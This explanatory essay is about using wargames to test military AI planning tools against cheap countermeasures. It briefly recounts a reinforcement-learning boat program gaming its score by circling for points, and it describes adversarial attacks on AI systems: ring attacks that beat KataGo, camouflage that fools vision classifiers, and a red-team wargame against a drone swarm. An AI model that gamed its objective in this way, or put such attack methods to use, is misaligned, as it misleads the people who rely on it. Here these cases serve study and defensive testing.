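# Wargaming as a test of AI decision support against low-tech opponents

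## What is being tested, and how?

A wargame is a model of conflict in which the decisions of opposing players shape events, without combat. Armed forces have played such games for about two centuries, often to find the weak points of a plan before an enemy does. Many military staffs now plan with AI decision-support systems, which sort information, predict events or propose plans but leave the decision to people. The question is whether a wargame with an inventive opponent who chooses moves freely can show how such planning fails, especially against cheap and simple methods.

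In a hypothetical case, a naval staff has to keep a narrow strait open to merchant ships. An officer describes the task to a planning tool and asks for courses of action (COAs), each a complete option for carrying out the task, with forces, timing and routes. The tool returns a ranked list within a minute. The top plan is to strike the opponent's headquarters and missile launchers on the first night and sail the convoy on the second. The staff checks fuel, ranges and weapons and finds nothing wrong. The plan is feasible in every detail, but it fails. The opponent has stopped using its radios and sends its orders by courier. Several of the launchers on the staff's map are decoys. The small boats that meet the convoy have been lying among fishing boats, where no sensor has marked them as military.

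It isn't obvious what went wrong there. The data were incomplete, the tool ranked a plan that depended on them, and the staff checked whether the plan could work but not how the opponent might respond. Officers with paper maps might have made the same mistake. Inspecting the software alone would miss most of this, so the test should cover the staff and its tool together, against an opponent who is trying to beat them.

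### From data to a ranked list

Staffs exist because no commander can take in everything that bears on a decision. In the traditional arrangement described in *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), each section handles part of the information and gives its judgement to the commander. AI tools now do part of that work.

The most prominent of them is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by searching for objects in drone video. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone images, and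 analysts confirm or reject the label. Language models help analysts find patterns across thousands of these detections. They can also summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects in the same interface.

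"Course of action" can mean anything from a choice of weapon for a target to a plan to hold a strait for a month, which is much harder to produce. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of Maven in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The course of action he showed was essentially a choice of weapon. Public evidence is fairly good for that kind of task but thin for the harder kind of planning, and some of it is close to advertising. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video was an "extended Palantir commercial". CSIS points out that Palantir's 2023 demonstration, in which an assistant proposes courses of action and helps to carry the plan forward, showed capabilities that the company was still planning.

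People decide at several points along this chain: when they validate a detection, when they choose an option and when they order the action. How much protection that gives depends partly on how they treat the software's output. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates can lead operators to defer too readily. Nor does human approval repair bad data. On the first day of the 2026 air war against Iran, US strikes killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. (Breaking Defense, which recounts this, does not tie the error to Maven, and notes that such errors happened before AI too.)

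### The systems in service

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Between those dates, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with the system's help in the war with Iran. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened access on 1 October to personnel at every level of the commands concerned. Poland signed a contract for the software in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

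The system's underlying models change, though. Its language functions ran on Anthropic's model Claude until a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic went to court, and CSIS found it unclear which company's model would come next. Kane and Chaudhry also note that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A wargame held in spring may well test a tool that has little in common with the one in use under the same name by autumn.

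Agent Network is newer, and much less is known about it. The US Department of War (the present name of the Defense Department) announced its launch in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that the network does not itself select or strike targets. Agent Network is one of the department's priority AI projects, which had a July deadline for first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. In November the Pentagon renamed the office in charge the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue, according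 to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

ChatGPT Mil is an AI decision-support system when a staff uses it for planning or logistics. It is a version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified work, available since August 2026 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Department of War lists planning and logistics among its purposes, and an OpenAI official suggested that logisticians might use it to draft transport requirements. Officials told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that they did not want models on the portal used for combat, but a convoy plan can fail because of its fuel deliveries as easily as because of its target list.

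### What makes it a game

Wargames often contain computer simulations, and people confuse the two. When a simulation runs by itself, both sides follow rules that programmers wrote beforehand. Analysts can run it ten thousand times with different random numbers, which is a great advantage. But if the programmers never thought of couriers, the simulated opponent will not use them in any of those runs, whereas a player in a wargame can think of them during the game.

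A field exercise puts real troops and equipment on real ground, so it can reveal that a radio doesn't work or that a crew is exhausted, which a game can only assume. But it may not include a serious opponent. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven partly through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the training progressed from basic simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. In the best-known result, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. That result concerns speed and manpower. It doesn't show whether Maven can cope with an opponent's decoys, because practice targets don't put any out.

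An experiment changes one thing, keeps the rest as constant as possible and compares the outcomes. In 2025, for example, the US Air Force compared courses of action generated by AI with those of human planners. A single wargame played with an AI tool is not an experiment, because nobody knows how the same game would have gone without the tool. Organisers can turn wargames into an experiment by playing a scenario many times, with and without the tool. But the more freedom the players have, the less alike the games are, which makes their outcomes harder to compare.

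### One turn at the strait

The players in a wargame sit in groups called cells. Blue is the side whose plans are being tested, Red is its opponent, and White consists of the controllers who run and judge the game. A turn in the strait game might go like this.

White begins by giving each side the information it would have. For Blue this includes the sensor reports that feed the planning tool, which White has to invent from the positions of Red's pieces because there are no real sensors. Blue asks the tool for courses of action, argues about the ranking and orders the first-night strike with twelve missiles. Without knowing this, Red moves its headquarters, sends its orders by courier and keeps its boats in harbour for another day.

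Adjudication is the process of deciding what happens when the players' moves interact, using rules, software or expert judgement. White might combine a table of hit probabilities, dice and a retired officer's opinion of how fast couriers travel. Suppose it rules that seven missiles hit decoys, three hit real launchers and two hit an empty building, and that Red's next orders arrive six hours late because couriers are slow. Blue learns only that there were twelve explosions, because that is all it could observe.

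A lot hangs on the seven decoys. If White had assumed that Blue's analysts always recognise a decoy, the strike would have gone far better with exactly the same moves on both sides. Should that assumption be wrong, Blue's success is a model artefact: a game result that comes from an error or simplification in the game's model and not from the players' choices. (The same goes for Red's success if White makes decoys too convincing.)

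The turn above is free play, in which each side chooses its own moves and either can win. White could instead order Red to switch its radios back on so that Blue's staff can practise finding a headquarters. This is scripting, which means fixing moves or outcomes, in advance or by order during the game, regardless of what the players decide. Scripting can be sensible for training, but it is misleading to present the result later as a victory over a thinking opponent. Critics allege that roughly this happened with Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US exercise.

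### Attacking the plan or attacking the software

A red team is a group of people who think and act as the opponent in order to find weaknesses. In AI security, red teaming usually has the narrower meaning of attacking the software directly, for example with a malicious instruction in the text that a language model reads, or with corrupted training data. In adversarial wargaming, the red team, or Red, tries to win a war. It may attack the software if that helps, or ignore it and target the plan, the staff or the supply of information.

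In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) start from the complaint that red teaming of generative AI concentrates on the model and neglects the surrounding system and real-world harm. STPA-Sec, the method in the title, works backwards from the losses a system must prevent to the unsafe commands that could cause them, and then to the attacks that could cause those commands. They ran a wargame in which a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a base. One human operator supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer-vision model detects intruders. The Blue team knew the system and chose its defences, while the Red team designed attacks with incomplete knowledge of the system.

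Red came up with 21 attacks. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least in part, including 3 that succeeded fully. One attack relied on disguise, and it failed because Blue marked its own forces with machine-readable tags. Another used a printed pattern to confuse the vision model. The game did not settle whether this would work, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical red teaming could. A third used distraction. The drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous, so Red used something ambiguous to draw them away from the real threat. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

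In that last case the vision model may have made no error. A test of the model alone could therefore have missed the problem that the game found, but the game could not show whether the printed pattern works. The game's numbers should carry little weight, and 10 out of 21 is not a failure rate, because this was a single game about surveillance, not planning, and the players compared attacks with defences on paper.

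In the strait scenario, too, AI red teamers would test whether a forged report can make the tool rank a bad plan first. A wargame can show whether Blue's officers notice that something is wrong, and what they do on the next turn if they miss it.

### What counts as low-tech

A low-tech counterstrategy is a cheap or simple way to deny, deceive, overload or bypass a technically superior opponent. A method counts as cheap or simple relative to what it defeats. Couriers are not especially cheap once their labor and lost time are counted, but they are simple, and they can leave expensive satellites, aircraft and analysts with no radio traffic to intercept.

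Small commercial drones are hard to classify. A quadcopter from a shop contains a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link and a computer that keeps it level, but whether it is low-tech should depend on what the user has to provide. Other people designed the drone and launched the navigation satellites, so the buyer needs only a modest sum and some practice. If the drone then draws out a missile that costs a hundred times as much, or floods a staff with alerts, it qualifies as low-tech because it demands far more money or effort from the defender than from the user.

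The label "low-tech" can't be stretched indefinitely. Suppose Blue jams the radio link and Red responds with its own guidance software, which takes engineers, a workshop and months of testing. Each drone may still be cheap, but Red has paid for much more than drones, and the contest begins to look like one between two technically advanced forces, one with lower unit costs. There is no sharp line between the two situations. In a game, White can at least charge Red for everything it must supply itself, including engineers, and can apply the label to how equipment is used rather than to the equipment itself. One shop-bought drone over a road would then count as a low-tech counterstrategy, but a thousand of the same model controlled by Red's own planning software would not.

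## How can simple methods defeat AI-supported planning?

A simple trick can make AI-supported planning fail at any step, from data collection to the staff's choice of a plan. A wargame can reveal a failure at a given step only if its organisers have made that failure possible in the game.

### Missing and false data

The simplest method is to avoid producing signals that sensors can collect. When an opponent sends orders by courier, as Red did in Millennium Challenge 2002, software that relies on sensor data may treat the lack of signals as a lack of activity. But people can follow a courier. American intelligence traced one to the compound in Pakistan where US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, even though the compound had no phone or internet line.

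A game can show this failure only if White bases Blue's sensor reports on what Red does each turn. If Blue's tool reads from a file that White wrote beforehand, Red can switch off all its radios and Blue's map will look the same. White also needs a rule for late and lost messages, or Red can switch from radio to couriers without any drawback.

False data breaks the recognition step instead, through decoys that look like real objects or disguises that hide them. In 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed in 2024 that the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers that compare what is below them with a stored image. RFE/RL quotes her saying the same about computer-vision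 models that look for planes. Her remarks are good evidence that the method worries people who use such software, but they don't show that the tyres ever protected a bomber.

A single fixed probability that Blue sees through such a trick is too crude for a game. A second look from another angle, or with an infrared camera, should improve Blue's chances, but it should also take time and occupy a sensor that Blue could have used elsewhere.

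### Tactics absent from the training data

A recognition program learns from examples, and it can fail on anything that doesn't resemble them. The best-known military story about this comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad. A group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and one walked up behind a fir tree that he had stripped and was holding in front of him. (WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) makes it 300 yards,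 but otherwise tells much the same story.)

The software had learned to recognize people walking, and a somersaulting Marine looks different. The story is fairly weak evidence because it comes from one official's account of one prototype with less than a week of training data. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. The Marines also had an advantage that few enemies get, because they had supplied the training data and knew exactly what was in it.

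But the same weakness appeared in a real war in 2026. When Ukraine stepped up its AI-assisted drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles, the Russians painted zebra stripes on some of the vehicles. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes push a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images used to train the classifier. He adds that any particular paint job would work only briefly, because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

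The trick works roughly from its first use until the next software update, so a wargame has to track dates. White should let Blue retrain its software, and should decide how many striped trucks Blue has to photograph first. White also can't rely on a table of detection ranges, because the table won't cover a Marine in a cardboard box. It needs the actual detector, or at least someone who knows what the detector was trained on.

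### A Go program that learned by playing itself

To rank plans, a tool needs some idea of how the enemy will respond. If its developers take that idea from their own side's doctrine, the tool will favour plans that work against an enemy who thinks as they do. It's hard to measure how much this matters in war, but in the board game Go, researchers have been able to play thousands of games and count the results.

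In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a group of stones that the opponent completely encloses is captured. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. The search uses KataGo's own network to predict the opponent's replies, which was accurate in training because the opponent was also KataGo.

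Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for an adversarial policy, a way of playing that defeats one particular AI system even if it is weak against others. They trained a new network, which began with random moves, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it got KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's actual network, which it could do for any position, but it had no access to that network's weights. A network that loses every game learns very little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

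A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker the researchers trained got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the formal scoring rules. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

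They repeated the search against the patched version and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then encloses the ring from outside and captures all of it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. Even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, an unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. This attack took more compute than the earlier one, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

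The attacker is bad at Go. Human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every professional. An amateur can see that the ring is in danger and save it, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A staff looking at a similar confidence figure on a planning tool would get no warning.

One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous handicap. A person can therefore carry out this kind of attack once somebody has found it. Finding the attack was harder, because Go players had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

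### How far did the defences help?

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost 50 games out of 50 to the retrained KataGo. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this improved version, and the attacker won again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's original type was the cause. Newly trained attackers beat all three. In the table below, the figures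 for the 2022 and May 2023 versions are from Wang and colleagues. The 27% is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by Tseng and colleagues, and the other figures are from their paper.

| Defending program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, with the passing rule | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring | 32 | 0% |
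| Same | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, with more such training | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% |
| Same | New ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

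The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker that won 81% of games against moderate search won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. But the attacker from the last of the nine rounds still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. The variations are minor to a human player and no harder to defend against, but training KataGo on one did not reliably prepare it for the next. The "gift" attack was new, and led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

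Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the program is far better than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the defenders knew which attack to prepare for. Changing the type of network didn't help, so they suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that trains only against an equal opponent that evaluates positions the same way may never encounter the situations it misjudges.

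If that is right, training against a varied population of opponents should help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in a two-player game, in which a new program learned to exploit each of several programs that had already been trained. Those that had trained against many opponents were generally harder to exploit than one that had trained without an opponent, but the exploiter still ended up winning more than half its games against every program.

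Other recent work suggests that the problem isn't limited to Go. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removes some of the legal moves of a program trained by self-play, somewhat like jamming or a blocked road limiting a commander's options. The experiments used mostly small poker games. Carefully chosen removals were 2.2 times as effective as random ones in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531, and further training did not help the programs recover. Weak spots are also getting easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require training an attacker to find situations in which a program plays badly.

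In a wargame, Red should be free to think differently from Blue's tool and should have time to practise against it. White can also have the tool predict Red's move each turn and record the prediction next to what Red actually does. Testing against one good Red team isn't enough to approve a tool, though. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 attackers against six defended programs and found that the strongest attackers against one defence were seldom the strongest against another. A Red team may therefore have to start its practice again after the tool is updated.

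### Where the Go analogy stops

The Go attacker had a frozen copy of its victim and could lose to it any number of times. An enemy in war seldom has a copy of the other side's planning tool. He gets few trial runs, people die in them, and the other side is watching and may change its software between them. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that practising against the actual target matters. Without further training, their attacker won only 6.1% of games against one other strong Go program and 3.5% against another. Human players did use the ring attack successfully against several programs, so an attack can spread after people understand it. An enemy could also practise on a publicly available model and hope that the military one has the same weakness.

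War has no fixed rules, so both sides have more options than players do in Go. The Go attacker could only place a stone or pass, on a board that both players could see, whereas Red can hide its boats, bribe a harbour pilot or wait for bad weather. Blue can postpone the convoy or send a patrol to look at the launchers, and one bad night may not decide the campaign the way one captured ring decides a game of Go.

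Many planning tools don't learn by self-play. A language model learns about opponents largely from text, so its blind spots probably differ from those of a Go program trained by self-play. The Go experiments show that a system can be superb on average and still have a flaw that a weak player can exploit, but a navy can't use them to estimate how often its own tool would fail.

### Many cheap threats

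Red can also produce more threats than Blue can handle, without interfering with Blue's data or predictions. Blue's process then fails between detection and decision, when somebody has to work out which alerts matter. Since 2024, Russia has sent cheap unarmed drones, made partly of foam and plywood, alongside the armed ones it launches at Ukraine. Ukrainian air defenders have to tell them apart or use ammunition on all of them. This example comes from air defence rather than AI-supported planning, but a staff that reviews a tool's alerts also has limited attention.

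The AI tool can make this worse by generating targets faster than analysts can check them. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives an illustration in which human analysts identify 100 targets a year and an AI system generates 50 a day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 50 targets require almost 17 hours of analyst time a day, even before Red deploys any decoys. If decoys double the list, Blue must find more analysts, check less carefully or fall behind.

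Overload can easily go unseen in a game because players often get to consider everything on the table before the turn ends. To reveal it, White has to run a clock, limit the number of people who can check alerts and keep count of Blue's missiles.

### A measurable goal that is not the real goal

The algorithm ranks the options by a measurable score, which may be a poor stand-in for what the commander wants. WashU mentions an example from Scharre's book, in which a program steered a simulated boat. In that experiment, which OpenAI published in 2016, the program earned points for hitting targets along a racecourse. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. It scored higher than human players, even though it crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race.

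At the strait, a tool might rank plans by how many launchers they are expected to destroy, while the navy's purpose is to get merchant ships through. Destroying launchers often helps ships get through, but if Red builds decoy launchers, Blue can appear to make progress by destroying decoys that never threatened the ships. The boat program had no enemy, so it shows only that ranking can go wrong without an enemy's interference, and an enemy who guesses what the tool counts could make the problem much worse.

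Shereshevsky has a related worry that AI may lead commanders to strike more targets simply because they can. The laws of war permit attacks on many targets that armed forces have traditionally left alone, sometimes only because they lacked the capacity to strike them, and AI removes that limit. His argument is theoretical, not an empirical finding.

White should therefore score the mission separately from whatever the tool maximises. In the strait game, White would count the ships that arrive, over enough turns for Blue to run short of missiles. This count would reveal whether Blue's tool is reporting success on every turn while no ships reach the harbour.

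### Do staffs accept the machine's picture?

These errors affect a plan only if the staff fail to catch them. Experiments have found that people sometimes rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), and sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants play a simple drone-warfare simulation. Eight images flashed for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then came back without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been an enemy or a civilian ally, heard a robot's opinion, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed,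 participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3% in the second, with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

A study of future officers found far less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 people in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted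 for age, AI knowledge and other differences, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is by far the more common error. The 45% figure looks too high because it seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easy trials × 4/9 with advice, or about 524). If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting good advice.

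An experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues provides better evidence for aversion. It used a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

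These results may be compatible, because people probably defer more to a machine when they can't check its answer. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image to compare with the robot's opinion, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The participants also differed, so this is a guess. If it is right, the staff at the strait is at risk of deferring too readily to the AI, because nobody in the room can look at the launchers.

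The tool's track record also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A game that opens with a deception may therefore test Blue when it is most suspicious. White should use real staff officers as players, let the tool be right for several turns and record what the officers check before Red attempts any deception. It would also help not to tell the players that the game is about trusting AI.

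### When simple methods fail

People sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and trusted their own mistaken judgement.

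AI may well spot some deceptions that people miss. Software can compare today's image of a launcher with every image from the past three months and flag a launcher that hasn't moved. It can also check a photograph against radar and infrared, which paint and tyres may not fool, and it doesn't get tired. Few cases of this are public, but that may not mean much, since an army that sees through a decoy has good reason to keep quiet, and the tricks people write about are mostly the ones that worked.

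Many simple tricks don't work. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple, hand-programmed attacks, and none did well against the patched KataGo. Finding one that did took a long computer search. Zebra stripes have a drawback too. As the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out, humans still fly the drones remotely, and a pilot can easily spot a striped truck.

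A wargame has to let Red's tricks fail in these ways. Otherwise Red will beat any planning staff, with or without AI, and its victory will be an artefact of the game's model.

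## What happened in Millennium Challenge 2002?

Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August of that year, is the most famous case of a low-tech opponent beating a high-tech force in a wargame. In the usual account, a retired Marine general with speedboats and motorcycle couriers sank an American fleet in ten minutes, and the Pentagon then refloated the ships and rigged the rest of the game. Much of this is right, but the speedboats did little of the damage, and a good deal of the damage may have been due to faults in the simulation. The usual account also omits Operational Net Assessment, the planning database that was supposed to warn the staff of Blue, the American side.

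The general, Paul Van Riper, gave his account in a secret memo dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, 11 years after a researcher at the Archive requested it. The memo is one angry participant's account, so it is strongest as evidence where the people he criticised agree with him.

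### A theory to test

Congress ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015). About 13,500 service members took part at nine live-force sites and 17 simulation sites. U.S. Joint Forces Command called it the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted.

The exercise tested a theory called "rapid decisive operations". Under this theory, an American force that understood its enemy well enough would win quickly by striking the few points that mattered most, without grinding down the enemy's whole army. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, states the hypothesis more formally. The US force of 2007 could beat a determined enemy of 2007 in this way if a better-prepared headquarters, informed by an Operational Net Assessment, used every kind of national power, from diplomacy to military force.

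The scenario was set in 2007. A faction in "Country Red" had seized islands in a vital waterway and interrupted oil shipments. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), an analysis of the Navy's part of the exercise, describes how the ranges and coastal waters of the south-western United States stood in for Red's territory. Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 under Van Riper, who played a rogue general. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked him as a "devious sort of guy". On the eve of the exercise, Kernan promised free play and said that Red had "the ability to win here".

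Red's freedom had limits from the start, some of them absurd. Red could not begin an offensive at night because White, the control group, didn't have enough staff to run the game around the clock. White also refused Red's request to have terrorists shoot down an airliner carrying Blue's troops or supplies, saying that the computer processing Blue's deployment had too little memory to stop and change the run. Blue had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to own by 2007. By Van Riper's count, Blue's ships fired 67 more anti-ballistic missiles than would have existed by then, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

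One early decision by White mattered more than these. Van Riper had planned to lay mines and fire missiles from merchant ships while Blue's fleet was still on its way. White ruled this out because Blue could not have revised its orders before play began. The fleet therefore entered the Gulf unharmed, but was within Red's reach when play began.

### The strike and the refloated fleet

On 25 July Blue and its partners sent Van Riper's character eight demands, with a deadline two days later. The United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, and he concluded that Blue would attack no matter how he replied. On 26 July he rehearsed his own attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft, keeping them over land. Blue didn't react. Early on 27 July a second group of amphibious ships, which carry landing troops, passed through the strait, and Red attacked.

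Zenko describes missiles fired from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft keeping radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The ships' Aegis air-defence system could not keep up. Red sank 19 ships, including five amphibious ships, several cruisers and the aircraft carrier, and Bell conceded that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper remembered the attack lasting "five, maybe ten minutes".

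Kernan had only 36 hours with the real troops who were waiting at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and at Fort Irwin for a parachute drop and a landing. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. He had White refloat the simulated ships, which is common in large exercises, and play continued.

Van Riper objected mainly to what came next. On 29 July White changed the night rules so that only Blue could start a fight. The same day the exercise director began sending Red's orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper's memo reproduces a message from that afternoon, which lists each of Red's air-defence batteries and notes which are "illuminating", meaning that their radars are on. In the first phase of the plan, these batteries would absorb Blue's strikes. In the second phase, White would turn them off if Blue had failed to destroy them.

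White also forbade Red to fire at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland, but White refused, saying this did not fit his character. Van Riper answered that the character prepared for him was clearly willing to use them. Kernan later gave the more practical reason that contaminated ground would have caused delays, and the transport planes could not wait. When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him he was playing out of character. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

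By his account, the scripting then increased. On 5 August, Blue's planners found that they could not assemble enough force to take four islands, so White had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue was also hunting for the rogue general. Red had entered his position in the simulation on 1 August, but Blue's sensors failed to find him. From 5 August, White scripted his location each day until Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August, as planned. This makes the search look successful on paper, even though the unscripted search had failed.

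### Four ships or nineteen?

People usually quote Zenko's figure of 19. Van Riper's memo has a table that lists the losses ship by ship, with a retired naval officer's judgement beside White's ruling. The officer had 30 years' experience in surface warfare and had commanded a group that teaches sailors damage control. The table separates ships that Red destroyed from ships it put out of action. More than a dozen are marked as put out of action, and White ruled at least half a dozen of those "fully operational". White counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

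The expert's total is unreadable in the public copy of the memo, so it can't confirm the 19 directly. Zenko's "sunk" probably includes ships that were still afloat but useless, which would make the two accounts close. They still differ on the number of amphibious ships lost, with four in the memo and five in Zenko. Gallup and colleagues' timeline records only that Red "hit" the carrier group and an amphibious group.

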